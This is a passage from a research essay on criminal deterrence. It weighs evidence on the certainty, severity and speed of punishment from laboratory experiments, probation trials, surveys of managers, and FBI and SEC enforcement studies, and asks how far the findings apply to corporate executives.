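The Italian and American findings can be reconciled if, as Nagin suggests, the first months or years of a sentence deter but additions to an already long sentence deter little. Most of the Italians faced moderate sentences, to which the pardon added a definite number of months, while California added decades. This pattern supports the argument from discounting in the economic theory, and it gives little reason to think that a 25-year fraud sentence deters much more than a 15-year one. It is less informative about the choice between a fine and a year in prison, where severity may matter more.

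### Laboratory tests with the same expected penalty

None of these studies compares equal changes in certainty and severity. Laboratory experiments can, because the researcher sets both. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 students at the University of Queensland decide in 30 rounds whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, while not complying risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the chance of inspection and the size of the fine while keeping the expected fine the same. At the end, she paid the students according to their choices in one round drawn at random.

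Severity deterred more than certainty in the rounds where compliance cost more than the expected fine. In those rounds, a one-point rise in the chance of inspection, offset by a smaller fine, lowered the probability of compliance by slightly less than one point. Of ten direct comparisons, six favoured severity, two showed no significant difference and two favoured certainty, one of them significantly. In the rounds where compliance was cheaper, the mix of inspections and fines made little consistent difference.

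Friesen also had the students choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83 percent were risk-averse. In Becker's model, such people should respond more to severity than to certainty, so her result fits the theory. She argues that students are a better guide than convicted criminals to offences such as fraud and false advertising, because many students will become managers. This is reasonable, but the students were playing for about 30 Australian dollars and had no reputation at stake.

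Becker's model is less accurate for people who like risk. *Who is Afraid of the Stick?* (Engel and Nagin, 2015) reports an experiment designed so that neither stigma nor impatience could affect the results. Participants who disliked risk responded more to severity than to certainty, as the model predicts. But those who liked risk responded more to certainty only when the sanction was so frequent and severe that offending would lose them money on average. A taste for risk therefore explains at best part of why certainty seems to matter more outside the laboratory.

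Experience may also be part of the explanation. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 students and online participants faced repeated temptations to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines worked better than rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same. Announcing the size of the large fine in advance did not remove the difference. The advantage of more frequent inspections was greatest when inspections were rare, and disappeared when they were moderately common.

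Teodorescu and colleagues connect this to people's known tendency to give too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience. Someone who breaks a rule twenty times without an inspection starts to behave as if inspections never happen, so the size of the fine hardly matters. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) found something similar when they tested cheating on a short quiz. With only a 1 percent chance of a check, changing the punishment did not seem to affect cheating, while more checking generally reduced it.

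People who learn about a risk from a description may make the opposite mistake. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, mentions that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If that applies to punishment, even a small rise in the perceived chance of being caught could have a large effect on behaviour. Both mistakes make perceptions of certainty important, but a person who has got away with an offence before may be more likely to underestimate the risk. A finance director who falsifies the accounts every quarter without consequences resembles Teodorescu's participants more than Friesen's.

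Speed cameras provide a test outside the laboratory. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used the driving histories of more than a million cars to compare drivers just below and just above the speeds that triggered a ticket or a higher fine. Receiving a ticket reduced speeding by a third and the chance of another ticket by 70 percent. More than doubling the fine had little further effect. These results show specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it, and the drivers seem to have learned mainly that the cameras worked. An executive who commits a small violation and gets no response from regulators may learn that the rules are not enforced.

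### Speed and the HOPE programme

The case for speed starts from the idea that people give less weight to punishment the further off it is. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that swift, mild punishment suits criminals in particular, because crime attracts reckless and impulsive people. They cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's point that no parent tells a child that misbehaviour carries a 50 percent chance of being grounded in nine months.

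The theory is less clear than this suggests. Nagin notes that paying a fine later is always better, but that a person may rationally want to get a prison sentence over with. Some defendants may find years of waiting worse than starting their sentence sooner. The earlier worked example discounts delayed punishment but leaves out the dread of waiting for it, so it may overstate how much delay weakens the threat.

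Hawaii's HOPE programme put the idea into practice. Judge Steven Alm started it in 2004 for people on probation, who stay out of prison as long as they obey certain rules. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations such as failed drug tests accumulate until a judge revoked probation and imposed a long sentence. HOPE began with a warning from the judge, followed by frequent random drug tests. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment could be arrested immediately and usually spent a few days in jail before returning to probation.

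In a randomised trial, 21 percent of HOPE participants had a new arrest within a year, compared with 47 percent of people on ordinary probation, according to Bulman (2010). Judges revoked probation for 7 percent of the HOPE group and 15 percent of the other group. In the HOPE group, 13 percent of drug tests were positive, compared with 46 percent in the other group. Hawken and Kleiman also report that the length of jail stays made no difference to later violations, which fits the view that severity matters least. The difference between the groups became smaller over time. The National Institute of Justice's *A Hopeful Approach* (2017) reports that over 76 months, HOPE participants averaged 0.91 new charges and the others 1.12.

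Dozens of similar programmes followed, and the institute, which is the research agency of the US Department of Justice, paid for a larger test. Researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. This time HOPE did not reduce reoffending. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives these figures:

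| Outcome in the four-site trial | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40 percent | 44 percent |
| Probation revoked | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| New conviction | 28 percent | 26 percent |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the programme had no clear effect on how often participants committed crimes. HOPE participants did keep more of their appointments and were more likely to pay their fees and fines.

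The four sites generally followed the model closely, so poor implementation does not obviously explain the results. The National Institute of Justice suggests that the courts, police and jails may have worked together less well than in Hawaii. Some places also limited how long a person could serve after losing probation, which may have weakened the threat behind the short jail stays. The researchers did not rule out that HOPE could work in some settings. But *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) concludes that HOPE is unlikely to produce better results at lower cost for broad groups of moderate-risk and high-risk probationers.

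Even HOPE's success in Hawaii could not have shown that speed was responsible, because the program made punishment faster, more certain and milder at once, and added a clear warning. A trial of speed alone would have to keep certainty, severity and warnings the same in both groups.

The case for speed is therefore much weaker than the case for certainty. Several natural experiments and randomised trials of policing, in different places, support the claim that a higher chance of being caught reduces street crime. The main evidence for speed is one very good result from Hawaii, which a larger trial failed to reproduce, and neither trial isolated the effect of speed. Tyler's ranking of speed above severity is hard to justify from these studies, since the Italian pardon provides at least some evidence that severity deters.

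### What may carry over to executives

The people in this research differ from executives in many ways that matter for deterrence. Doleac (2020) cites figures showing that 74 percent of felony defendants in American cities in 2009 had been arrested before and 58 percent had been convicted before. In the Italian sample, about four in five had committed drug or property crimes, a third had been in permanent employment before prison, and fewer than one in a hundred had a university degree. Van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, warn against assuming that findings about street and violent crime apply to corporate misconduct, where the evidence on inspections is mixed.

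The argument for speed probably applies least well to executives, because it assumes that offenders are impulsive, and a manager who plans a fraud over several quarters is not. Faster prosecution may still be worthwhile, since witnesses forget and money disappears, but the HOPE results are no reason to expect it to deter such a person.

Executives may also respond more to severity than the young men in Florida did, if Friesen's students are a good guide to them. But adding years to long sentences may well have a weak effect on executives too, especially if most of the harm of prison to the offender comes early in the sentence, as Polinsky and Shavell suggested.

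Nagin notes that informal sanctions may depend more on being caught than on the sentence. This is the best reason to think that certainty matters for executives too, but these sanctions deter only if employers and colleagues react when an executive is caught.

Punishment may deter only when the chance of being punished is above some minimum. Van Rooij and Fine cite evidence of such a threshold, and the National Institute of Justice concludes that even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. Friesen's students knew the odds of an inspection in every round, whereas an executive has to guess the odds of being caught. If that guess is close to zero, the students' strong response to larger fines is a poor guide to how the executive would respond to the threat of a longer sentence.

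## What managers and convicted executives say about the risk of punishment

Court records don't show how likely executives thought they were to be caught, so researchers have to ask. Most have asked ordinary managers what they would do in a hypothetical situation. A few have compared chief executives' fear of punishment with inspections of the organisations they ran, or interviewed convicted executives.

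*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that conventional legal threats affect corporate behaviour less than classic deterrence theory predicts, even though executives have much to lose. Studies of managers have produced conflicting results on this point, partly because they covered very different offences and punishments.

### How a vignette study works

In a vignette study, respondents read a short story about someone who breaks the law and say how likely they would be to do the same. Researchers randomly vary some of the details. If half the respondents read that the company fired the last offender and half read that it did nothing, a clear difference between the two groups' answers must come from that detail.

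Researchers usually also ask managers how likely and how serious they think punishment would be. These beliefs are weaker evidence because researchers don't assign them at random. Managers who expect prosecution may be less willing to offend because they fear it, but scrupulous managers, who would be unwilling anyway, may also assume that wrongdoers get caught. Most vignette-study findings about legal punishment rely on such beliefs.

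Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment Revisited*, asked people about one precisely described offence because they thought this would give better answers than earlier surveys had. The first surveys had generally found that certainty of punishment deterred crime and severity did not. But people who had offended without being caught might have learned to expect no punishment, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers then began to question the same people repeatedly, and generally found that neither certainty nor severity mattered much compared with informal sanctions and moral beliefs, a result Klepper and Nagin also doubted.

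### Tax evasion and the chance of prosecution

Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *Tax Compliance and Perceptions of the Risks of Detection and Criminal Prosecution*, asked 163 students on an evening master's course in public management about tax evasion by a hypothetical plumber. The students' average age was 35, and nearly all were or had been middle managers. The plumber earned $35,000 in wages, which his employer reported to the tax authority, and either $5,000 or $15,000 from private jobs. Respondents considered hiding 25, 50 or 90 percent of the private income and, separately, exaggerating charitable donations by the same percentages. For each case, they estimated the chance of detection, the chance of prosecution after detection, and the likelihood that they would take the risk themselves.

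Respondents who thought detection more likely were less willing to evade. Klepper and Nagin found no detectable effect from the chance of prosecution when they measured it on a continuous scale. But when they compared respondents who put that chance at zero with those who put it higher, they estimated that any chance of prosecution lowered the likelihood of evading by 14 to 20 percentage points, from an average of only about 20 percent.

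Klepper and Nagin consider this a very powerful deterrent, but the estimate is less certain than that suggests. For evasion of average size, they could not statistically distinguish the reduction from zero. They also left out one case, in which the plumber had unusually large donations. Even respondents who saw no risk of prosecution put their likelihood of cheating in that case at 4 percent, so the threat could hardly reduce it further.

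If the finding is right, middle-class managers fear prosecution so much that even a small chance of it deters them, and raising the chance from 20 to 40 percent adds little. This differs from the idea that punishment deters only above some substantial minimum probability. It also gives some support to Buell's argument for visible prosecutions in many industries, since deterrence would depend mostly on whether executives believe that someone like them could be prosecuted.

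Respondents also thought the chance of detection depended on both the amount hidden and its share of the true figure, but the chance of prosecution depended only on the share. Klepper and Nagin had predicted this, because someone who leaves out a small part of their income can plausibly claim to have forgotten it. They also predicted that people would fear prosecution less where the law was complex or ambiguous, but their survey could not test this because both offences in it were blatant. This prediction matters for executives because their offences often involve accounting judgements or legal advice, which make an innocent explanation easier to give.

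### Environmental offences and the opinion of colleagues

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, used stories about a manager called Lee to ask about offences committed for a company. In some stories, Lee ignored an order from an environmental agency. In others, Lee discharged toxins into a local waterway at levels 200 percent over the limit. The researchers varied the company's finances, ethics and internal controls, whether a superior had asked Lee to commit the offence, and what the company had done to an earlier offender.

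The 161 respondents judged 237 stories, rating their own chance of acting like Lee from 0 to 10. About 70 percent of the ratings were zero, so the researchers compared zero with any higher rating. Thirty-eight percent of respondents admitted some chance of offending.

The researchers measured legal sanctions by multiplying the likelihood of arrest and of a personal lawsuit by how serious each would be. They used the same method for informal sanctions, which were the loss of a job, of future job prospects and of business associates' respect if the company found out but the authorities did not. A rise of one standard deviation, a common unit for how widely answers vary, lowered the odds of being willing to offend by 43 percent for legal sanctions and 51 percent for informal ones. If 30 in 100 managers were willing to offend at first, such a rise would reduce the number to about 20 for legal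 sanctions or 17 for informal ones. Because each measure combines likelihood and seriousness, the results cannot separate the effect of certainty from that of severity.

Informal sanctions seemed to deter respondents less when they expected the offence to help their careers, though the evidence was only suggestive. For a respondent who expected no career benefit, the predicted probability of offending fell from 31 percent when informal sanctions were low to 6 percent when they were high. For one who rated the chance of a benefit at 5 out of 10, it fell from 47 to 30 percent.

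The details that the researchers varied at random had less effect. Reading that the company had fired or severely reprimanded an earlier offender made no statistically significant difference, nor did ethics training, audits or an anonymous hotline. The sample was small, and most of these estimates were in the expected direction, so modest effects remain possible. Still, the strong results for sanctions come from respondents' beliefs, and the randomized details did not confirm them.

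The respondents also came from two very different groups. One consisted of employees at a steel company and a paper company. The other came from a commercial list of people who made environmental decisions in organisations of many kinds. When Simpson and colleagues analysed the groups separately, each kind of sanction had a statistically significant effect in only one of them:

| Group | Respondents | Change in odds with stronger legal sanctions | Change in odds with stronger informal sanctions |
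|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and paper companies | 70 | 49 percent lower | 35 percent lower, not significant |
| Commercial list | 91 | 10 percent lower, not significant | 63 percent lower |

The researchers combined the groups because the effects ran in the same direction and a larger sample gives more precise estimates. That is defensible, but the claim that both kinds of sanction deter managers depends on the combined sample. The separate results are too imprecise to show whether employees of large companies fear the law more and their colleagues less.

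### Moral beliefs and the threat of punishment

Many respondents may have answered zero because they thought the offence was wrong. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson examined this possibility in a 1996 vignette study of four corporate crimes, and Simpson and colleagues later adapted its theory. Intentions to offend depended on legal and informal sanctions, moral judgements and the organisation. But among people with strong moral objections, what they stood to gain or lose from the crime made almost no difference.

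Legal threats could then matter a great deal to a minority of managers and still have a small average effect. If 80 managers in 100 would refuse on principle, a threat that stopped half of the other 20 would change only ten decisions. How well such threats deter executives depends largely on how many of those who reach the top belong to that minority, which the study could not show.

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on American managers' intentions. Their intentions depended on whether they considered the act unethical and on what they expected to suffer if others linked them to it, even without legal punishment. The legal threat seemed to work indirectly, by influencing both.

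If managers learn from prosecutions that a common practice is wrong, prosecutions could prevent offences by people who never think about prison. The standard theory leaves out this effect because, according to *Deterring Corporate Crime*, it assumes that criminal law influences people only through the threat of official sanctions. The effect remains a conjecture, because managers who already think a practice is wrong may also be quicker to expect punishment for it.

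But legal threats can matter even when moral beliefs do too. In the plumber survey, respondents who considered evasion wrong were much less willing to evade. When Klepper and Nagin accounted for these beliefs, their estimates of the effects of detection and prosecution did not change.

### Nursing-home executives and their inspection records

Vignettes don't show whether managers would do what they say. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) avoided this problem by comparing the beliefs of 410 Australian chief executives with inspectors' findings. The executives were directors of nursing at nursing homes with about forty employees on average. The researchers chose these homes because most had no middle managers who might break rules without the director's knowledge, so any effect of the director's fear of sanctions on the organisation's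 behaviour should be easiest to see there.

Inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, checking 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. Their ratings were reliable: nurses who rated homes independently on the same day reached very similar results. The directors estimated how likely the authorities were to discover serious failings and impose each of five sanctions, and how bad each sanction would be. From these answers, the researchers calculated each director's total expected penalty across the five sanctions.

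This total had almost no relation to how well homes met the standards (a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Directors who thought the state government was likely to detect failings ran slightly better homes (a correlation of 0.10), but this effect disappeared in the fullest analysis. Braithwaite and Makkai also tested groups that sanctions might deter more, but found no significantly stronger effect among owners, directors of profit-making homes, less emotional people, people who had thought about the legal consequences, or people who believed less in the law.

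On average, the directors put the chance that the federal government would discover six continuing failures at 76 percent, and the chance that it would then cut off all funding at 42 percent. The researchers considered such expectations unrealistically high. Buell, by contrast, attributes optimism to managers who commit fraud. Both accounts can be true, because a director asked about obvious and persistent failures has no reason to assume that anyone is hiding them, while a person planning a fraud expects to hide it well.

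These results seriously challenge the vignette studies, but they concern a different kind of misconduct. A home can fail a standard because its building is old or its staff are overstretched, without anyone deciding to break a rule, and older homes did score worse. Falsifying accounts requires a decision, so fear of punishment has more opportunity to prevent it.

The punishments were also mostly civil and were imposed on the home. The typical director considered a prosecution with a $2,000 fine half as bad as losing federal funding for new residents, and losing the home's licence eight times as bad. Replacing the fine with the prospect of prison for the owner gave much the same results, but no court had ever imprisoned anyone for these failures, and many directors did not own the homes they ran.

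The interviews also took place after the inspections, which may have changed what directors believed about the risk. And comparing directors with one another cannot detect a fear that all of them share equally. The results are good evidence that differences in fear did not explain differences in care, but they do not show that the homes would have performed as well without sanctions.

### What convicted executives recall

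Surveys about punishment also remind people of it, so a manager who has just estimated the chance of arrest may give it more weight than they would at work. *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* reports on conversational interviews with managers that covered several themes. The managers generally did not think about deterrence when they faced ethical choices at work. When they did think about legal sanctions, they had in mind offences such as embezzlement, bribery and employee theft, not crimes committed for the company's benefit.

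For *Why They Do It* (2016), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School visited, telephoned or corresponded with nearly fifty convicted executives. Most had not carefully weighed the benefits of their crimes against the possible punishment. Soltes concluded that they had largely followed their intuition, as people do in most decisions, and had felt little connection to the people they were harming.

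News of other executives' convictions might lead an executive who underestimates the risk of punishment to revise that estimate. An executive who never considers punishment has no estimate to revise, and may respond more to a colleague or lawyer who objects before the decision.

Convicted executives are by definition people whom the law failed to deter, so interviews with them may understate its effect. Suppose 1,000 executives are tempted to falsify their accounts. Fear of prison stops 900, the other 100 go ahead, and prosecutors convict 20 of them. A researcher who interviewed only those 20 might conclude that executives don't think about prison, even though fear of it stopped 900 others. The interviews also leave out offenders who escaped conviction and may have planned more carefully.

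Memory and self-interest may also distort the accounts. Years after a conviction, executives may find it more comfortable to remember acting without thinking than to admit they took a calculated risk. Soltes's work is good evidence about how some executives come to offend, but without interviews with executives who faced the same temptation and refused, it cannot show how many others the law deters.

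### Whether power makes people discount risk

The managers in the vignette studies had limited power. If power makes people more optimistic, these managers' answers overstate how much a founder or a president fears punishment. In five studies, Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky found that people who felt powerful, or had been led to feel powerful, tended to see less danger in risks and to take more of them (*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, 2006).

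Other researchers could not reproduce a well-known finding that powerful postures make people take more risks. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap (2010) had 42 people hold either expansive or contracted postures for two minutes. In the expansive group, 86 percent then took a small gamble, compared with 60 percent of the contracted group. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with 200 people. Those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful but did not take more risks. Carney later said publicly that she no longer believed the effect was real.

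The failure concerns posture, so it doesn't refute Anderson and Galinsky, but it is a reason to be cautious about small experiments of this kind. Power may also have the opposite effect on people who could lose it. In *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (2007), Jon Maner and colleagues found that people with a strong desire for power made more cautious choices when their position was insecure. A founder whose shares guarantee control of the company might therefore take more legal risks than a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. This is speculation, since briefly feeling powerful in a laboratory is very different from running a company or a government for decades.

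### What stated intentions can show

Simpson and colleagues cite research finding that what people say they would do correlates reasonably well with what they do, but consider the question unsettled. Respondents probably understate their willingness to break the law, even in anonymous surveys. If they understate it by about the same amount in every version of a story, researchers can still compare versions to learn which circumstances make an offence more tempting. But they cannot use the answers to estimate how many real offences another ten prosecutions would prevent.

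Vignette studies are also unlikely to reach the people most willing to offend. Simpson and colleagues approached 48 companies. Three agreed to take part, and one of them later withdrew. Only about 12 percent of the people on the commercial list who received an invitation opened the survey.

Very few respondents in these studies resemble a billionaire founder, and none resembles a head of government. Only 7 percent of the steel and paper employees were in upper management. Most respondents from the commercial list were executives, but the organisations in a sample the researchers checked had an average of 14 employees. These respondents could seldom afford years of litigation or expect a president to consider pardoning them.

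The findings on informal sanctions may be the hardest to apply to the very powerful. Two of the three losses in Simpson and colleagues' measure were a job and future job prospects. A founder who controls a majority of shareholder votes is hard to fire, and one with a billion dollars does not need another job. A head of government can lose office, but the colleagues whose disapproval might matter often owe their positions to that person.

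## Natural experiments on enforcement against business

Researchers have used natural experiments and similar comparisons to study how the threat of punishment affects what people in business do, not just what managers say about it in surveys. Most of this work concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, which can bring civil cases but not criminal ones. Evidence on criminal enforcement is scarcer, and the best of it comes from the FBI's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

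### The FBI's move to counter-terrorism

Before the September 11 attacks, the FBI led more than half of the white-collar investigations that ended in prosecution, according to TRAC's *White-Collar Crime Prosecutions for 2021 Continue Long Term Decline*. It then moved many agents to counterterrorism. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that between fiscal years 2000 and 2004, the number of agents working on financial crime fell by almost 20 percent, from 1,641 to 1,335. New financial-crime cases fell by 40 percent, and referrals to prosecutors fell from 6,794 to 4,193. Federal prosecutors told the auditors that they did not believe any other agency could completely fill the gap.

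Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, asked whether white-collar crime rose most where the FBI shifted the most agents away from it. The shift varied widely by office. Phoenix halved its financial-crime agents over those four years, while New York used slightly more. Because an office might have moved agents off fraud when it had little fraud to investigate, Nguyen used a reason for the shift that was unrelated to fraud, the size of the local Muslim population. FBI offices counted local Muslims and mosques after the attacks to set informal quotas for terrorism cases, according to The Nation's *We're in the Midst of a White-Collar Crime Wave*.

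Her method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. In an invented example, two areas each had 100 frauds a year before 2001. Afterwards, the area whose FBI office moved many agents had 150, and the area whose office moved few had 120. Fraud rose in both, perhaps because of the economy. The extra rise of 30 in the first area is the estimated effect of losing more agents.

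Nguyen found that white-collar referrals fell significantly more at offices that shifted more of their attention to terrorism. Wire fraud (fraud by telephone or electronic message), illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then increased more in the areas those offices covered.

Her measures of crime avoid much of the problem of unobserved offences. According to The Nation, they included suspicious activity reports that financial institutions file and share trades probably made on inside information, neither of which depends on the FBI opening a case.

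The design still assumes that fraud would have changed by about the same amount everywhere if the FBI had left its agents where they were. Areas with large Muslim populations are probably more urban than others, and around 2001 a stock-market boom ended and a run of accounting scandals emerged. If those events led to more fraud in big cities, the increase would look like an effect of the FBI's shift. Bank staff may also have become more watchful after the attacks, especially in areas with many Muslim customers, and filed more reports without any rise in fraud. This second objection applies less to the insider-trading result, which doesn't depend on reports from bank staff.

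Reduced incapacitation may also explain part of the rise in crime, since members of a fraud ring who stay out of prison can commit more frauds. Insider trading is again better evidence of deterrence, because someone with a single valuable tip may have no later offences for the FBI to prevent.

The results are harder to apply to chief executives, because the FBI cut small cases much more than large ones. The Inspector General's figures show how far the changes differed by type of crime:

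| Type of case | Agents, 2000 | Agents, 2004 | Cases opened, 2000 | Cases opened, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 499 | 337 | 10,383 | 5,372 |
| Telemarketing fraud | 60 | 16 | 215 | 56 |
| Other wire and mail fraud | 244 | 165 | 1,727 | 1,062 |
| Health care fraud | 418 | 377 | 1,244 | 1,081 |
| Corporate fraud | 159 | 258 | 524 | 457 |

The number of agents on bank fraud cases worth less than $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, while the number on larger cases fell by only 15 percent. Corporate fraud became the FBI's top priority in financial crime after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. It opened fewer corporate cases in 2004 than in 2000, but it used nearly twice as many agents per new case and referred 375 cases to prosecutors, up from 303. Some of the growth in agents may reflect a change in record-keeping, since the FBI had replaced one category of securities fraud with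 five.

A senior manager who falsified a large company's accounts may therefore have faced a higher risk of investigation in 2004 than in 2000. However, some prosecutors told the auditors that the FBI had moved experienced white-collar agents to counter-terrorism and that the quality of its complex cases had suffered.

Nguyen's study is the strongest evidence that white-collar crime rises when criminal enforcement weakens, but many of the offenders probably committed fairly small frauds. Since January 2025 the federal government has moved agents to immigration work (more than 25,000, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren), which may make another test possible.

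### Civil enforcement and insider trading

Insider trading means trading shares on important information that the public does not have, in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or not to use it. It suits research on deterrence because it affects share prices, which researchers can measure whether or not the SEC catches anyone. If people who know about a planned takeover buy the target's shares, the price tends to rise before the announcement, and researchers call this rise a run-up.

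In *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity* (2017), Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready found that stock-price run-ups before takeover bids and earnings announcements were smaller when the SEC had more resources for enforcement. In civil insider-trading cases that the SEC filed between 2003 and 2011, prices also moved much less on the days when insiders traded than earlier research had found for the 1980s. The researchers consider this consistent with a greater fear of enforcement.

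This evidence is weaker than Nguyen's in that it lacks a comparison group of unaffected companies, because the SEC's resources change for the whole country at once. Governments also tend to give regulators more money after a scandal, when companies, lawyers and journalists are more alert too. A run-up can also come from rumours or good guesses as well as crime.

Smaller price movements could also mean that insiders had learned to hide their trades better. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023) tested how insiders adapt to legal risk. They used 530 SEC investigations, covering more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018, according to an article of the same title from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024). They also studied two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the risk was higher, insiders traded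 less aggressively, traded earlier and concentrated on more valuable tips.

This is close to what Becker's theory predicts. In Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's model, an insider knows that a larger trade will move the price more and affect the chance of being caught, and expects a penalty proportional to the profit. Insiders in the data seem to have made a similar calculation, unlike many of the convicted executives whom Soltes interviewed. The study shows that legal risk made offenders more careful and selective, but it can't measure how many people were deterred altogether, because everyone in the data traded illegally.

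*Perks or Peanuts*, a study of corporate insiders' dollar profits, used changes in SEC budgets and the introduction of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting and disclosure, to examine the effect of enforcement. When enforcement was more intense, the percentage return on insiders' trades fell, but their dollar profits did not always fall significantly. Those profits were usually trivial, with a median abnormal profit of $464 a year. Someone who earns millions has little reason to risk a career for that amount, so the typical insider is not a good guide to the few who could make a fortune from a single trade.

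The same study has a clearer result on the US short-swing rule, which requires corporate insiders to give up any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months. Insiders were 104 percent more likely to complete such a pair of trades when they could keep the profit, and those trades were larger and more profitable than the ones completed just inside the six-month limit. Insiders evidently paid close attention to a rule that would take their gains almost automatically. This fits the argument that certainty matters a great deal when conviction also removes the gain, although the short-swing rule does not require a conviction.

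Insiders who know that their company's accounts are false can earn much more by selling their shares before investors find out. *The factors affecting illegal insider trading in firms with violations of GAAP* (2016) examined such sales at companies that had broken US accounting rules. Insiders' net sales were more than $19 million lower when the estimated likelihood of SEC enforcement was 10 percentage points higher, and more than $24 million lower when the likelihood of a private lawsuit was higher by the same amount. Insiders may have sold less for other reasons, but the figures suggest that private lawsuits can worry them as much as the regulator does.

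The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced tougher criminal penalties. After it passed, the effect of SEC enforcement became stronger, while the effect of private lawsuits did not. This may be because the SEC can share evidence with prosecutors, so a civil investigation carries some risk of a criminal one. If so, part of the apparent effect of civil enforcement may come from fear of prosecution, but too much else changed in 2002 to be confident of this.

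The effect of a crackdown may also fade. *Short memories?* (2020) measured how much information seemed to leak into trading before S&P 500 companies announced their earnings, from 1995 to 2015 (summarized by the researchers in *How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). It looked at actual enforcement actions, whereas most earlier work used the SEC's resources as a proxy. Leakage fell immediately after an action, and fell more if the SEC had been inactive for a long time. When the SEC imposed tougher sanctions than before, the effect lasted about 24 months.

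That last result is some evidence that severe punishment deters wealthy and well-informed people, at least for a while. The wider pattern resembles the laboratory finding that people start to ignore a risk that hasn't materialised for a long time. So an isolated prosecution of a famous executive might change behaviour for a year or two but have little effect on the next generation of founders.

### Distance from the regulator

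Companies close to a regulator's office may think about the regulator more often and hear more about its cases. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, used this idea to study aggressive accounting, which they measured by restatements, or corrections to financial reports a company has already published. Companies were less likely to restate their accounts if they were closer to the SEC or in areas where it had been more active. The SEC was also more likely to investigate companies near its offices, which Kedia and Rajgopal attribute to its limited resources.

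Restatements are an imprecise measure of misconduct because many of them fix honest mistakes. Location is also not random, since companies near SEC offices are often in large financial centres, where they may be able to hire better accountants. But the direction of the result makes it more convincing, because closer scrutiny ought to uncover more false accounts and produce more restatements, yet companies near SEC offices had fewer. The true difference in behaviour could therefore be larger than the measured one.

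The closure of an SEC office provides a better test, because the regulator moves while the companies stay put. Trung Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen found that insider trading then increased significantly at nearby companies compared with similar companies elsewhere. Even without closures, illegal insider trading was more common at companies further from an SEC office. If the SEC chose to close offices where it expected little misconduct, that would not explain why misconduct increased afterwards. Together with the FBI results, this suggests that having investigators nearby reduces business crime, despite Nagin's doubts about how far investigation deters ordinary crime.

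More scrutiny could also discourage lawful behaviour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026) describes a natural experiment from April 2007, when the SEC gave its six district offices the same status as its five regional ones. The research concerns corporate risk-taking, not misconduct. Managers often value some freedom in their accounting because they can use it to smooth out bad results. If the regulator takes that freedom away, they may avoid risky projects that would have benefited shareholders. A fall in risk-taking under closer supervision would then be a harmful side effect of enforcement, and it would be wrong to count it as successful deterrence.

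### Whether executives learn from other people's cases

*The Deterrent Effect of Insider Trading Enforcement Actions* (Davidson and Pirinsky, 2022) tests general deterrence more directly, using insiders with ties to more than one company. After an SEC insider-trading case at one company, insiders exposed to the case earned significantly lower abnormal profits from their trades at other companies than insiders without that exposure did.

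This evidence is useful because the punishment fell on somebody else, and the researchers looked at trades in a different company from the one where the case arose. Tighter rules at the company under investigation are therefore unlikely to explain the change. Exposed insiders may have been deterred by fear of punishment, or they may only have learned what the law prohibits, which would also prevent offences but is not deterrence.

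Research described in ProMarket reached the opposite conclusion about a wider group, insiders at peer companies in the same industry. After the SEC announced an enforcement action, these insiders became more likely to profit from nonpublic information. The researchers concluded that the SEC may not effectively deter opportunistic trading across an industry.

Both results may be right. A director who watches a fellow board member face the SEC sees how intrusive and embarrassing the process is. An insider at a competitor may learn only that the regulator is busy elsewhere, or that the penalty was smaller than expected. ProMarket notes that the SEC has at times concentrated on small violations and minor offenders, and a wealthy executive may not think he resembles them. Buell argues that prosecutors must convict people whose situation looks familiar. The first finding fits that argument well,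 but the second suggests that working in the same industry may not make the situation familiar enough.

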